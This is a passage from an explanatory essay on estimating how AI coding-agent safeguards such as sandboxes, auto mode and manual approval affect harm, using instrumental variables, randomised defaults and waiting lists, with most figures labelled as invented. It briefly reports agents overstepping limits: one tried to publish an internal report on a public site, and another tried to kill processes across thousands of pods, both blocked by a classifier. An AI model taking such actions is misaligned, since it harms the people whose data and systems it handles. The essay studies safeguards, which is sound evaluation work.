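The researchers also tracked adopters over time without using the random assignment, and got estimates of 8% at Microsoft, below the experimental estimate, and 53% at Accenture, above it. Chance may explain much of either gap. Still, a company that corrected for selection bias using another company's experiment could make its own estimate worse.

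Accenture had abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. Its records of who used the tool are incomplete, but including it lowers the pooled estimate to 21%, so anyone using old experiments should also look for abandoned ones.

### Checking an instrument

Nobody can test independence and exclusion directly, but a bad instrument often leaves signs. Danieli, Nevo and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs*, reviewed highly cited studies from leading economics journals and found that about half of those using instruments looked for such signs.

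Most of these checks use a negative control outcome, such as an earlier value of the outcome, which should be unrelated to the instrument. One study in the review estimated the effect of watching Fox News on voting, using the channel's position in the local cable line-up as the instrument, because lower channel numbers attract more viewers. If places where the channel had a low number had already voted differently in 1996, cable companies may have taken local politics into account. The equivalent check for operating systems compares harm among Windows users and other users before the sandbox existed.

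When harm is rare, passing this check may not show that the groups are similar enough. With 100,000 users in each group of the invented example, chance could hide a difference in earlier harm of about 0.7 per 1,000. Dividing that by the 20-point difference in use gives an error of about 3.4 per 1,000, more than half the true effect. Failing the check doesn't always invalidate the comparison. Cui and colleagues compared 11 earlier characteristics across their groups, and two differed significantly even though the assignment was random.

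The analyst can also check whether the instrument predicts harm where it cannot change use. Suppose the instrument for auto mode is whether the model supports it. In organisations that have disabled auto mode, the choice of model cannot affect whether a session uses it. If sessions with newer models still have less harm there, the exclusion restriction has probably failed.

Another option is to test a similar variable that shares the instrument's suspected flaw but cannot affect use. Researchers studying whether US food aid causes conflict used American wheat production as their instrument. They also tested orange production, which depends on similar weather but does not supply food aid. For agents, the similar variable could be the operating system of a developer's second computer, on which the agent never runs. If that operating system predicts harm, developers' operating systems may reflect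 the kind of work they do.

This check can wrongly reject a valid instrument. People with Windows on their main computer often have it on their second, so the second computer's system would predict harm only because it predicts whether the main one can run the sandbox. The analyst must therefore compare people whose main computers have the same system. Danieli and colleagues found that only 24% of the papers using look-alikes reported controlling for the original instrument in this way. They also warn that a valid instrument can fail a check when the regression fits too simple a relationship, such as a straight line.

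### Why two valid instruments can disagree

If two instruments with different weaknesses give similar estimates, both become more credible. Agreement is less reassuring if they share a weakness, as operating systems and administrators' settings do because both depend on the employer.

Two instruments can give different estimates even when both are valid, because each one estimates the effect on the users whose setting it changes. In the invented example, three valid instruments give very different results.

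| Instrument (invented figures) | Change in harm per 1,000 | Rise in use | Estimate | Live database among users it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system supports the sandbox | 5.9 to 4.7 | 20 points | −6 | 30% |
| Random invitation | 4.7 to 4.1 | 30 points | −2 | 15% |
| Administrator's mandate | 4.7 to 3.6 | 80 points | −1.375 | 10% |

Support for the sandbox affects people who already want it, an invitation affects people who need prompting, and a mandate affects everyone who would otherwise go without it. With enough data, a statistical test that assumes valid instruments give the same estimate would reject these three.

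Different instruments can also compare the safeguard with different alternatives. When auto mode is temporarily switched off, sessions go into Manual, but developers whose administrator bans it permanently may start bypassing all checks. The two estimates could therefore have opposite signs.

At LinkedIn, moving one campaign's advertisement up a place raised clicks by about 12%. Friedberg and colleagues cite another study that found a 51% increase for a move from second place to first. Both estimates could be right. The other study compared advertisements with almost equal relevance scores, for which position probably matters more, and it covered only the top two places, while the 12% is an average over the top 30.

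Before explaining why two estimates differ, the analyst should check that the difference is larger than chance would produce. Cui and colleagues suggest that pressure from managers at Accenture may have led developers to adopt Copilot without expecting much benefit, which could explain why the estimated effect was smaller there than at Microsoft. But the difference is 9 percentage points with a standard error of about 23, so it may be due to chance.

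If the gap between the estimates is too large to be due to chance, the analyst can compare the users whose choices each instrument changes. In the table, the effect is largest where live databases are most common, as expected if the estimates differ only because the instruments affect different users. If the largest estimate came from the users with the least to lose, a flawed instrument would be a more likely explanation.

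## Changing the default setting

In the invented example, an administrator's mandate raises use of the sandbox by 80 percentage points because developers have no say. Turning the sandbox on by default can raise use almost as much while leaving developers free to switch it off. Many users will leave the setting as they find it because they are busy, don't know it exists or don't mind which way it is set. Rewording an invitation to turn the sandbox on has little effect on these users, but nearly all of them will keep using it if it is on by default.

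### Randomising the default for new accounts

When someone creates an account, the company can randomly choose whether the sandbox is on or off by default, with half of the accounts getting each setting. Both groups see the same setup screens and can change the setting whenever they like. After a month, the analyst compares all the accounts that started with the sandbox on with all those that started with it off, including accounts whose users later changed the setting.

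New accounts suit this better than existing ones because they have no saved settings to override. The company also doesn't have to announce anything, because new users see no change, and this avoids the warning effect that can spoil an invitation experiment. But new users may not be typical. In Anthropic's autonomy study, they let the agent run with full automatic approval about half as often as the most experienced users did, so the sandbox's effect in the first month may differ from its effect a year later.

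In the invented example, 20% of users turn the sandbox on when it is off by default, and 4.7 per 1,000 users suffer harm in a month. When it is on by default, 90% have it and 3.7 per 1,000 suffer harm. The intention-to-treat effect of the default is therefore −1.0 per 1,000, and dividing by the 70-point rise in use gives

$$\frac{3.7 - 4.7}{0.9 - 0.2} \approx -1.4$$

per 1,000 among the users whom the default moved. The larger rise in use also makes the experiment cheaper. It needs about 66,000 accounts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in harm, compared with 190,000 for the invitation.

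The division is valid only if the default changes nothing for people who would have had the sandbox anyway. This condition could fail even if the setup screens are identical. A developer who switches the sandbox on by hand has probably read about it and may shorten the list of network addresses the agent can reach. If the sandbox is on by default, that developer may never look at the list. If this raised the always-takers' harm rate from 6 to 7 per 1,000, the difference between the two halves would shrink to −0.8 and the estimate to about −1.1. The −0.8 would still be the right figure for deciding whether to change the default, because it includes the effect of these developers taking less care.

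### Why the same sandbox seems to do less

The invitation experiment gave an effect of −2.0 for the same sandbox. Changing the default gives a smaller average effect because it also brings in users who have less to gain. It brings in the 30% of users who would have accepted an invitation, for whom the effect is −2, and another 40% who would have ignored one, for whom it is −1. The weighted average is (0.3 × (−2) + 0.4 × (−1)) ÷ 0.7, or about −1.4. The last 10% switch the sandbox off.

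A company can randomise users into three groups that get an invitation to use the feature, the feature on by default, or neither. Use is 50% with the invitation and 90% with the default, so the company can directly estimate the effect on the additional 40% who use the feature only when it is the default. Harm is 4.1 per 1,000 with the invitation and 3.7 with the default. Dividing the difference of −0.4 by 0.4 gives an estimated effect of −1.0 per 1,000 among those additional users.

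The default prevents 1.0 case per 1,000 users, compared with 0.6 for the invitation, so its smaller effect per person moved is not a reason to reject it. The smaller effect does matter for forecasts. A company that multiplied the invitation's effect of −2.0 by the 70 points it expected the default to add would predict 1.4 fewer cases per 1,000 users, but the actual reduction would be 1.0.

Real users might follow the opposite pattern. People who never open the settings menu may also be the least likely to notice a bad command. If so, turning the sandbox on by default would reach the users who need it most, and the estimate would rise.

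### Volunteers and default customers in Sacramento

The best evidence on how volunteers differ from people enrolled by default comes from electricity pricing. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment by the public utility in Sacramento, California. One of the new price plans charged 75 cents per kilowatt-hour between 4 and 7 p.m. on twelve very hot days each summer, when the standard plan charged 9 to 18 cents, but was slightly cheaper than the standard plan for the rest of the summer.

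The utility randomly chose some households to invite to the plan and others to enroll unless they objected, and a control group heard nothing about it. The invited households got two mailings, door notices and two months of phone calls, while those in the default group received only one packet and a reminder postcard.

| Critical-peak plan | Invited to join | Enrolled by default |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the plan at the start | about 20% | 96% |
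| Cut in hourly use at critical peaks, per household assigned | 0.129 kWh | 0.305 kWh |
| Same cut, per household on the plan | 0.658 kWh | 0.330 kWh |

Volunteers cut their electricity use by about a quarter, from an average of almost 2.5 kWh per hour. Households on the plan by default cut theirs by half as much on average, but there were so many of them that the default saved more than twice as much overall. Extrapolating from the volunteers, by assuming that 96% of households would respond as they did, would have given a cut of about 0.63 kWh per household assigned, twice the actual figure.

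The default group also contains people who would have volunteered. To estimate the effect on those who would neither join nor leave, Fowlie and colleagues divided the difference between the two groups' results by the difference in enrolment, as in the three-group sandbox experiment above. These passive households made up more than 70% of the sample and cut their use by 0.242 kWh, a little over a third of the volunteers' reduction.

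This calculation assumes that the letters and calls affected electricity use only through enrolment. The researchers could partly test that because another group of households was encouraged to join but could not do so during the study. Their conclusions held even when they allowed conservatively for a direct effect of the encouragement. A company could run a similar test by inviting a few users to request a sandbox that it will not release until after the study, then checking whether their harm rate changes in the meantime.

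The gap between volunteers and passive households also narrowed in the second summer, because the volunteers responded less than they had in the first and the passive households responded more. A one-month experiment might therefore exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of user.

The gap probably isn't the same size for a sandbox. A household saves electricity at the peak only if somebody turns down the air conditioning or reprograms the thermostat, so people who pay no attention to the plan save little. A sandbox blocks a command whether or not the user knows it is there. Passive users should gain less from it than volunteers only if their work is less risky, or if they respond to a blocked command by switching the sandbox off. Manual approval is much closer to the electricity plan, because it protects only users who read the prompts. An experiment on volunteers who chose manual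 approval could greatly overstate the effect of making it the default.

### Claude Code's switch to auto mode

The largest recent change to a safety default in a coding agent was not randomised. Auto mode became Claude Code's default on 14 August 2026, as Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA*, a notice on the technology site 9to5Mac. According to Anthropic, how the change affected a user depended on their plan and on whether anyone had already set a default.

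| Situation on 14 August 2026 | New sessions |
|---|---|
| Pro, Max, Ultra or Team plan, no default set | Start in auto mode, with a notice |
| Same plans, user had saved another default | Keep that default, though the user may see a one-time question about switching |
| Team plan, administrator had set the default | No change |
| Enterprise plan, direct use of Anthropic's programming interface, or a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock | Auto mode remains optional |

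The date in the table is also only approximate for an individual user. According to Anthropic's documentation, the new default requires Claude Code version 2.1.228 on macOS and Linux and version 2.1.233 on native Windows, and older versions still start in Manual. Users who put off updating in August therefore got the new default later.

Anthropic said in August that it planned to extend the default to the remaining plans and platforms within about a month. Version 2.1.283 did so, except for the health-privacy configurations and non-interactive runs mentioned earlier. The changelog shows that a later version, 2.1.290, was in use by 6 October, so the extension came before then. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations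 switched.

### Reading the switch as an experiment

For a few weeks, some plans had the new default and others did not, so an analyst could use difference-in-differences, with the plans still on the old default as the comparison group.

Suppose, with invented figures, that harm falls from 5.0 to 4.5 per 1,000 users on the switched plans and from 3.0 to 2.9 on the others, so it falls by 0.4 more on the switched plans. Suppose also that the share of users working mainly in auto mode rises from 20% to 70% on the switched plans and from 20% to 30% on the others, a difference of 40 points. Dividing −0.4 by 0.40 gives an estimated effect of −1.0 per 1,000 among users who work mainly in auto mode because of the switch.

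The main obstacle is that the plans serve different customers, whose work may change at different times. Students and hobbyists on Pro might return to small course projects in September while companies on Enterprise keep doing the same work. If that alone lowered harm on the switched plans by 0.2, the true effect in the invented example would be −0.5, half the estimate. Checking whether the plans' harm rates moved together in earlier months would help, but auto mode was also changing then. Anthropic released it as a preview in March and made it generally available only on 10 July.

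Anthropic had also stopped charging for the classifier's tokens on 7 August. The price cut, or the test results in the same announcement, could have changed users' behaviour before the default changed. The "before" period should therefore end on 6 August, and the estimate would cover the combined effect of the new default, the price cut and the publicity. That leaves four weeks of data between general availability and the price cut, and less than eight weeks between the change of default and its extension to the other plans.

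The analyst should assign users to groups by their plan on 6 August and keep them there, even if they did not update or switched back to Manual. Dropping those users would reintroduce self-selection. For the same reason, Enterprise customers whose administrators had already made auto mode the default should stay with the other Enterprise customers. The rise from 20% to 30% in the invented figures includes them.

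Extending the change to the remaining plans allows a second test, with the plans that switched first as the comparison group. If harm on the Enterprise plan also fell relative to those plans after it switched, and by a similar amount per user moved, a coincidence such as the start of term would be a much less likely explanation. The price may have changed less this time, because Anthropic still counts separate classifier calls towards usage on Enterprise plans, though sessions checked by its own servers have no separate calls to count. The test works only if the effect of the first plans' own switch had settled by then.

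A random holdout would have avoided most of these problems. Anthropic could have left one account in ten in Manual for two months, chosen at random within each plan, and compared those accounts with the rest. The announcement mentions no such group. Any company about to change a default can easily do this by delaying the change for some users. The delay should be short if the new default adds protection.

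### Leaving manual approval and leaving bypass

The switch provides good evidence on what happens when people leave manual approval, but hardly any on what happens when they stop bypassing checks. To bypass checks in Claude Code, a user must start the program with a special option or save that mode as the default. Both override the built-in default, and a session that started without bypass mode enabled cannot enter it later. Users who bypassed checks on 13 August could therefore continue doing so on 14 August. Those who had saved the setting might see the one-time question and accept, but the new default did not switch them by itself.

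The switch may also have missed the most careful users, if they or an administrator had already saved Manual as their default. It moved people who had never expressed a preference, and they may approve actions more readily than a careful reviewer would. An estimate based on the switch would apply to those people, and it would not show whether auto mode is safer than bypassing checks.

A company might be tempted to fill this gap by forcing everyone into auto mode and measuring the overall change. With invented figures, the result could look like this:

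| Mode before the change | Share of users moved | Harmed per 1,000 before | Harmed per 1,000 in auto mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, reading every command | 75% | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Checks bypassed | 25% | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| Everyone | 100% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The overall effect is exactly zero, although auto mode harms three quarters of these users on average and helps the rest a good deal. A company that saw only the bottom row might conclude that the approval mode doesn't matter. A company that moved only the manual users to auto mode would see an effect of +1 and might withdraw auto mode, which would leave the people who had been bypassing checks without an alternative that suits them.

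Splitting the results by the mode each person used in the month before the change reveals both effects. In Claude Code's case, the split would show that few people left bypass, and that those who did had volunteered by saying yes to the one-time question. To learn about the others, the company could run an invitation experiment, showing the question to a random half of the users who have saved the bypass setting.

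New accounts can't be grouped by the mode they used before, but randomising their default can still show how many people the default keeps from bypassing checks. Anthropic says that Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. Suppose that after three months 25% of accounts that started in Manual bypass checks, compared with 10% of those that started in auto mode. The auto mode default would then have lowered the share by 15 percentage points. An experiment that ended after the first week, before people tired of the prompts, would miss this benefit and compare auto mode with manual approval when people were reviewing prompts most carefully.

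### Who opts out

Once a safeguard is on by default, the users who opt out become the self-selected group, and we can infer little about those who keep it. Comparing the two groups is therefore still misleading.

The table below compares the invented example before and after a change of default. In the second column, the 10% who opt out are average never-takers, with 4 harmed users per 1,000. In the third, they are developers whose agents deploy software over the network, which the sandbox keeps blocking. Their rate is 8 per 1,000. The rate among the other never-takers without the sandbox is 3, which keeps the average for all never-takers at 4.

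| Harmed users per 1,000 (invented figures) | Off by default | On by default, average users opt out | On by default, risky users opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on | 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Sandbox off | 4.4 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Observed gap | +1.6 | −0.3 | −4.8 |
| True effect on adopters | −6.0 | −2.4 | −2.4 |

The sandbox is the same in all three columns, but it appears harmful before the default changes. Afterwards it appears either almost useless or twice as protective as it is, depending on who opted out. The randomised comparison of defaults gives −1.0 per 1,000 in both cases. The third column resembles Microsoft's antivirus figures for Windows 8, where protection was also on by default.

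In Sacramento, opting out had little to do with what people stood to gain. Fowlie and colleagues calculated each household's bill from its electricity use in the summer before the experiment. About half of all households would have paid less on the critical-peak plan without changing their habits, and so would 48% of those who opted out of it. Households invited to join the plan were not clearly more likely to do so if they stood to save, even though they had a deadline. Fowlie and colleagues conclude that inattention explains the default's power better than procrastination or the effort of switching. For 96% of households, the plan would have changed the bill by less than $10 a month, so ignoring the letter was reasonable.

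People who opt out of a sandbox are likely to be a much less random group than households that opt out of a price plan. A household has to do some arithmetic to find out that a plan doesn't suit it, but a developer whose deployment is blocked knows at once that the sandbox is in the way. The sandbox most often interrupts developers whose agents try to access networks and files outside the project, where mistakes can also do the most damage. The analyst can check this in the records from before the opt-out by comparing how many commands the sandbox blocked for users who later opted out and for everyone else.

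Selection in Claude Code has also changed direction. Before the default switched, users had to choose auto mode. Now a terminal session may be in Manual because the user prefers to review production work or has just left auto mode to run something the classifier refused. Other possible reasons are an old version, an unsupported model or an organisation's rules. If Anthropic repeated its comparison of flagged sessions today, the ratio of 2.6 between manual and auto mode could rise or fall substantially even if both modes worked as well as before.

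These cases have become a little easier to distinguish. Since 15 October, Anthropic has included the approval mode and the classifier's verdict in the exported record of each permission decision. An analyst can now see the mode in any session that contains such a decision, even if the mode never changes. The record doesn't give the reason for the mode, so the analyst still needs the software version, the model and the organisation's settings to separate people who opted out from people who had no choice. The export had no such field in August, so a company studying the switch has to infer the mode of many earlier sessions from the default in force at the time.

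## Telling riskier users apart from users who take more risk once protected

A product can log the actions its safeguard blocks, so an analyst can count attempted harm as well as completed harm. Attempted harm covers every agent action that would have caused damage if nothing had stopped it, and completed harm covers only the damage that happened. Anthropic gives an example from its own staff's use of Claude Code, in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this, so the harm was attempted but not completed.

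If the agents of users who switched on a safeguard attempt much more harm than other users' agents, the safeguard may have led those users to take more risk (risk compensation), or their work may already have been riskier.

### Three explanations for the same logs

The invented example has so far counted only completed harm. Suppose that without the sandbox, 12 per 1,000 always-takers have a harmful attempt in a month, and all 12 are harmed. With the sandbox on, they give the agent riskier work, and 18 per 1,000 have a harmful attempt. The sandbox stops two thirds of these attempts, leaving 6 per 1,000 harmed, the same figure as earlier in the example. Among non-adopters, 4.375 per 1,000 have a harmful attempt, and all of them are harmed.

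Adopters' attempts are therefore 18 ÷ 4.375 = 4.1 times as common as non-adopters'. They were already 2.7 times as common before anyone had a sandbox, and adopters' attempts then rose by a factor of 1.5, from 12 to 18. An analyst who attributed the whole difference to risk compensation would wrongly conclude that the sandbox quadruples the risk people take.

The gap in completed harm, 1.6 per 1,000, is the sum of three parts. Selection bias contributes +7.6. Blocking contributes −8, because the sandbox would stop 8 of the 12 attempts that adopters would have had anyway. Changed behaviour contributes +2, because the riskier work adds 6 attempts and the sandbox stops 4 of them.

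Analysts cannot confirm this split from logs recorded after adoption, because every row in the table produces the same 18 attempts and 6 harmed users per 1,000 adopters, and the same observed gap of 1.6.

| Invented figures, per 1,000 adopters | Attempts without the sandbox | Selection bias | Blocking | Changed behaviour | Effect on adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier users, no change in behaviour | 18 | 13.6 | −12 | 0 | −12 |
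| The invented example | 12 | 7.6 | −8 | +2 | −6 |
| Same kind of users, much riskier behaviour | 4.4 | 0 | −2.9 | +4.5 | +1.6 |

In the last row, the sandbox causes more harm than it prevents. A sandbox that stops two thirds of attempts leaves completed harm unchanged if attempts triple, but in this row they grow by a factor of 4.1. In general, if a safeguard stops a share $b$ of attempts, completed harm increases only if attempts grow by a factor of more than $1/(1-b)$. This assumes the attempts that get through are no more serious than before, which may be false if people hand over more important systems to the agent.

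A count of refusals also overstates how much harm a safeguard prevents. With the invented sandbox, agents make 18 harmful attempts per 1,000 adopters, and the sandbox blocks 12. Without it, they would have made only 12 attempts, so the sandbox spares 6 adopters from harm, not 12. In another incident that Anthropic lists as prevented, an agent in a long-running session tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software). If the engineer would not have let the agent run that long without auto mode, then auto mode helped make possible the accident it stopped.

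### The same problem in insurance

People who buy more insurance sometimes claim more, and economists have two standard explanations. Under adverse selection, people who know they are at high risk buy more cover. Under moral hazard, the cover changes how people behave, as when a fully insured driver stops parking in the garage. The always-takers in the invented example show both effects, since their work was riskier to begin with and they then took on more risky work.

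In *Asymmetric information in insurance*, Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues point out that standard models predict a positive correlation between cover and claims if riskier people buy more cover, and also if people take more risk once covered. They found a positive correlation in French data, but a correlation like this cannot show what caused it.

Finding no correlation is also inconclusive, because advantageous selection (cautious people buying more cover) can offset adverse selection or moral hazard, as it did in long-term care insurance. *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Cohen and Siegelman, 2009) reviewed the evidence and found the correlation in some markets and groups of policies but not in others.

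Researchers cannot use control variables to learn how customers would have driven with less insurance cover, so they look for cases where they can observe the same people with and without the contract, or where the terms are set by chance after people sign up.

### Drivers who agreed to be monitored

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) uses data from 2012 to 2016 on more than a million drivers to study a monitoring programme at a large US car insurer. New customers could plug a device into their car that recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking. They got a small discount for joining and could earn a larger one for driving well. Monitored drivers made fewer claims, which could be because monitoring made them more careful or because safer drivers were more likely to accept it. Sandboxes raise the same statistical problem, although a sandbox may make users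 less careful, whereas monitoring should make drivers more careful.

Monitoring covered only the first six months of insurance, so Jin and Vasserman could compare volunteers' claims while the device was in the car with their claims afterwards. They used unmonitored drivers over the same months to remove any general trend. Volunteers made an average of 0.009 fewer claims each in the monitored half-year than in a later one, a 23% reduction. The device was active for only 142 days on average, so they calculated that monitoring for the full half-year would reduce claims by about 30%.

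During those first six months, volunteers made 0.014 fewer claims each than unmonitored drivers with similar characteristics. Changed behaviour accounts for 0.009 of this, or 64%. The remaining 0.005 is selection, meaning that safer drivers had opted in. The driving scores support this, because they still predicted claims after the device was removed. Drivers who scored one standard deviation worse than average made 29% more claims in the next half-year.

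If drivers learned better habits and kept them, the method would count that lasting change in behaviour as selection. Jin and Vasserman found no clear sign of such learning in drivers' earlier speeding records. About 27% of drivers who started monitoring dropped out, nearly all during a grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. The study counts them as unmonitored, so some of the selection may be people leaving after a bad score. The 30% also applies only to volunteers, and people who refused the device may be less able to change how they drive.

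A company could copy this design by giving volunteers a sandbox for a fixed trial month and then withdrawing it from all of them. If attempts fell from 18 to 12 per 1,000 when the trial ended, the drop would be due to a change in the volunteers' behaviour. The end date has to be the same for everyone. If users chose when to switch the sandbox off, some might do so because their work had changed, and the comparison would again mix self-selection with changed behaviour.

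The split between selection and behaviour in one market does not reliably predict the split in another. *Separating Selection and Incentive Effects in Health Insurance*, a study of Swiss policies, attributed 75% of the correlation between cover and spending to selection and 25% to changed behaviour, roughly the reverse of the result for drivers.

### Loans with a surprise in the contract

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, used random assignment to separate the two. A South African lender that typically charged 200% annual interest mailed loan offers to 57,533 former customers, each with a randomly chosen interest rate. Of these customers, 5,028 applied and 4,348 got a loan. After approval, 41% of borrowers learned that their actual rate would be lower than the rate offered. A random 47% of customers were also assigned an incentive that would let them keep the low rate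 on new loans for a year if they repaid on time. Borrowers learned about this incentive only after everything else was settled.

Two groups of borrowers accepted the same high rate in the letter, and one then got a lower rate at the branch. Both groups decided to borrow under identical conditions, so if one defaults more, the terms must have changed how people behaved. A second comparison is between two groups who paid the same low rate, one after accepting a high offer and the other after accepting a low one. Their terms are identical, so a difference in default must come from who accepted.

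In Karlan and Zinman's experiment, the promise of cheap future loans cut default by 13% to 21%, depending on the measure. This is strong evidence of changed behaviour, because borrowers with and without the promise had accepted the same offer. Borrowers who accepted offers at higher rates defaulted slightly more on every measure, as adverse selection would predict, but the differences were never statistically significant. Selection may be stronger among new customers, because the lender already knew that everyone in the experiment had repaid earlier loans well.

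The design depends on the terms being a surprise. Karlan and Zinman checked that the hidden rates did not predict who applied or whom the loan officers approved. No approved applicant turned the loan down.

Even this experiment cannot fully separate the kinds of people who sign up. Some may accept an expensive loan because their circumstances are risky, and others because they already expect to make little effort to repay. Karlan and Zinman could measure only the two together. Similarly, a developer might switch on an agent's sandbox in order to start running the agent overnight. The sandbox causes the overnight runs, but they are also the reason this developer volunteered. Volunteers may therefore increase their risk more than other users would with the same sandbox.

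### A waiting list for the sandbox

Karlan and Zinman suggest adapting their design to other products. The design needs one change for a safeguard, because nobody should get less protection than they believe they have. The company can openly vary when people get the sandbox. If always-takers wrongly thought the sandbox was on, they would give the agent the riskier work with nothing to stop the damage, and 18 per 1,000 would suffer harm instead of 12.

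Before launch, the developer announces the sandbox and lets users ask for it. It records who asks, turns the sandbox on immediately for a random half of them, and tells the others that they will get it in a month. During that month, it counts attempted and completed harm among all users, including those who did not ask. In the invented example, the users who ask are the always-takers.

| Harmed or nearly harmed users per 1,000 (invented figures) | Attempted harm | Completed harm |
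|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with the sandbox | 18 | 6 |
| Volunteers on the waiting list | 12 | 12 |
| Users who did not ask | 4.375 | 4.375 |

Volunteers still waiting for the sandbox and users who did not ask for it both lack it, so the difference between them, 7.625, is due to selection. Volunteers who have the sandbox differ from those still waiting only by chance and by the sandbox itself. Comparing attempts in these two groups gives the change in behaviour, a rise from 12 to 18, and comparing completed harm gives the total effect, −6.

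This experiment also needs fewer users than the invitation experiment. Everyone randomised wants the sandbox, so assigning it changes nearly everyone's setting. About 6,400 volunteers per group give an 80% chance of detecting the rise in attempts, and 3,900 per group would be enough to detect the fall in completed harm. If a fifth of users volunteer, the company needs about 64,000 users in total, compared with 190,000 per group for the invitation experiment.

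The waiting list can change behaviour. A developer who will have a sandbox in three weeks may put off a database migration until then, as the programmers in METR's experiment held back tasks they wanted to do with AI. If this lowered waiting volunteers' attempts from 12 to 10 per 1,000, the sandbox would appear to multiply attempts by 1.8 instead of 1.5, and its estimated effect on completed harm would shrink from −6 to −4. The company can check whether waiting volunteers' attempts dropped after the announcement. A shorter wait leaves less time to postpone work but also yields less data.

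Some volunteers will protect themselves while they wait, for instance by running the agent in a container. The comparison is then between the sandbox and whatever careful people use without it. That may be the right comparison for the company, but it will understate how much the sandbox blocks.

### A medical trial with a waiting list

*Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* (McCormack, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) tested whether men who knew they were taking a daily pill that protects against HIV would take enough extra risk to cancel its benefit. Earlier trials had given some participants a dummy pill, so nobody knew whether they were protected, which kept risk compensation out of the result. PROUD randomised 544 men at English clinics to get the pill either immediately or after a year on a waiting list, and told them which.

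Three men in the immediate group became infected with HIV, compared with 20 on the waiting list. The infection rate was 86% lower in the immediate group after adjusting for length of follow-up, so any extra risk those men took fell far short of cancelling the protection.

McCormack and colleagues also compared rates of other sexually transmitted infections, which the pill does not prevent. These should have risen if men on the pill were taking much more risk. Doctors diagnosed bacterial infections in 57% of the immediate group and 50% of the waiting group, but the immediate group had more tests (an average of 4.2 against 3.6) because they visited the clinic more often to collect the pill. After adjusting for the number of tests, the researchers found no significant difference. The adjustment is imperfect, since men who take more risk may also get tested more. In questionnaires after a year,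 more men in the immediate group reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners (21% against 12%), so some of them may have changed their behaviour.

An agent company can measure a similar outcome. A sandbox that confines the agent to the project folder doesn't stop it from deleting files inside that folder. If these deletions rise among volunteers who get the sandbox, those volunteers are probably giving the agent riskier work or watching it less closely. This inference holds only if the sandbox leaves the approval prompts in place. If it removes them, as Claude Code's auto-allow option does, more deletions could get through even if people took no more risk.

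The trial also shows how unusual volunteers can be. Men on the waiting list became infected at a rate of 9.0 per 100 person-years, about seven times the national estimate for men who have sex with men attending such clinics. The entry rules, which required recent sex without a condom, explain part of the difference, but McCormack and colleagues still found its size surprising. Someone who compared the infection rate of men on the pill, 1.2, with the national figure of 1.34 would have concluded that the pill did almost nothing.

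*Electronic health records to capture primary outcome measures* notes that the waiting group in this trial also provides a before-and-after comparison once its members get access. In the sandbox experiment, the waiting volunteers' attempts should rise from 12 to about 18 in the second month. If they stay at 12, the original difference was probably due to chance or something unusual about the first month.

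### Counting attempts equally in both groups

Attempted harm is harder to compare than completed harm because the sandbox itself records the attempts. It logs every command it blocks, but when it is off, an attempt is discovered only if it causes damage that somebody notices and reports. The difference in clinic tests created the same problem, though the gap between the groups was much smaller there.

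The fairest solution is to apply the sandbox's rules to every user's commands and record which ones it would have blocked. Doing this live would mean knowingly letting dangerous commands run, which few companies would want to defend. Checking saved commands later avoids this, but ordinary telemetry often omits the details of commands, so users would have to agree to share them.

Analysts should count users or tasks with at least one harmful attempt, rather than blocked commands. An agent often tries another route when a command is blocked, so one dangerous task may produce three blocked commands inside the sandbox. Outside it, the first command succeeds and the agent has no reason to retry. Many blocked commands are also harmless, so a reviewer who does not know which group the user is in should judge which ones would have caused damage.

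### Making people wait for protection

The waiting list delays a safeguard for people who have asked for it, and in the invented example they are the people with the most to lose. If 6,400 volunteers wait a month, about 38 more of them would suffer harm than if they had got the sandbox immediately.

Randomizing access to a feature is easiest to justify when some users would have to wait anyway, as with Anthropic's staggered switch to auto mode. A company that releases a feature in stages can randomize the order within each plan without making anyone wait longer on average. Randomizing access is much harder to justify when the feature is ready for everyone and clearly works.

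The company should also decide in advance what would end the experiment. In the HIV trial, an independent committee set a threshold for alerting the trial's leaders, and in October 2014 they offered the pill to everyone still waiting. Stopping early can exaggerate the estimated effect, because a trial is more likely to stop when chance has made the results look good, but this is acceptable when people are coming to serious harm.

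### Giving the sandbox to people who did not ask

A company that doesn't want to make anyone wait can give every volunteer the sandbox immediately and switch it on for a random half of the other users, who can switch it off. Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone in this random half keeps it on and their attempts rise only from 4.375 to 4.5 per 1,000. Suppose also that the sandbox stops a third of these attempts, because most of these users' accidents happen inside the project folder. Completed harm then falls to 3 per 1,000, so the effect on these users is −1.375 per 1,000, as in the original example.

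This is the right experiment for deciding whether to change the default, but it reveals less about the volunteers. With the sandbox on for both groups, volunteers have 18 attempts per 1,000 and the other users 4.5. That difference reflects who volunteered, but, as in the loan experiment, it combines the risk volunteers already carried with the extra risk they took once protected. To separate the two, the company would need volunteers' records from before the launch, which are reliable only if the volunteers' projects stayed the same.

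Users whose sandbox is on by default may not know about it, so it may not lead them to take more risk. A company could measure risk compensation without withholding protection from anyone by telling a random half of these users that their agent runs in a sandbox. Both halves have the same protection, so any rise in attempts among those who were told comes from feeling safer. The message should describe the sandbox's limits accurately and avoid talk of danger, since a warning could make people more careful and hide the effect.

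### What developers say about feeling protected

So far, the evidence of risk compensation among agent users is mostly self-reported. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 55.1% said they were more likely to grant permission when safeguards constrained risky actions. Three of the 18 people interviewed beforehand said they paid less attention to requests in a controlled environment because they relied on the sandbox. Neither the survey nor the interviews measured how much more these people allowed, or whether the extra permissions led to harm. Approving more requests inside a good sandbox may also be sensible.

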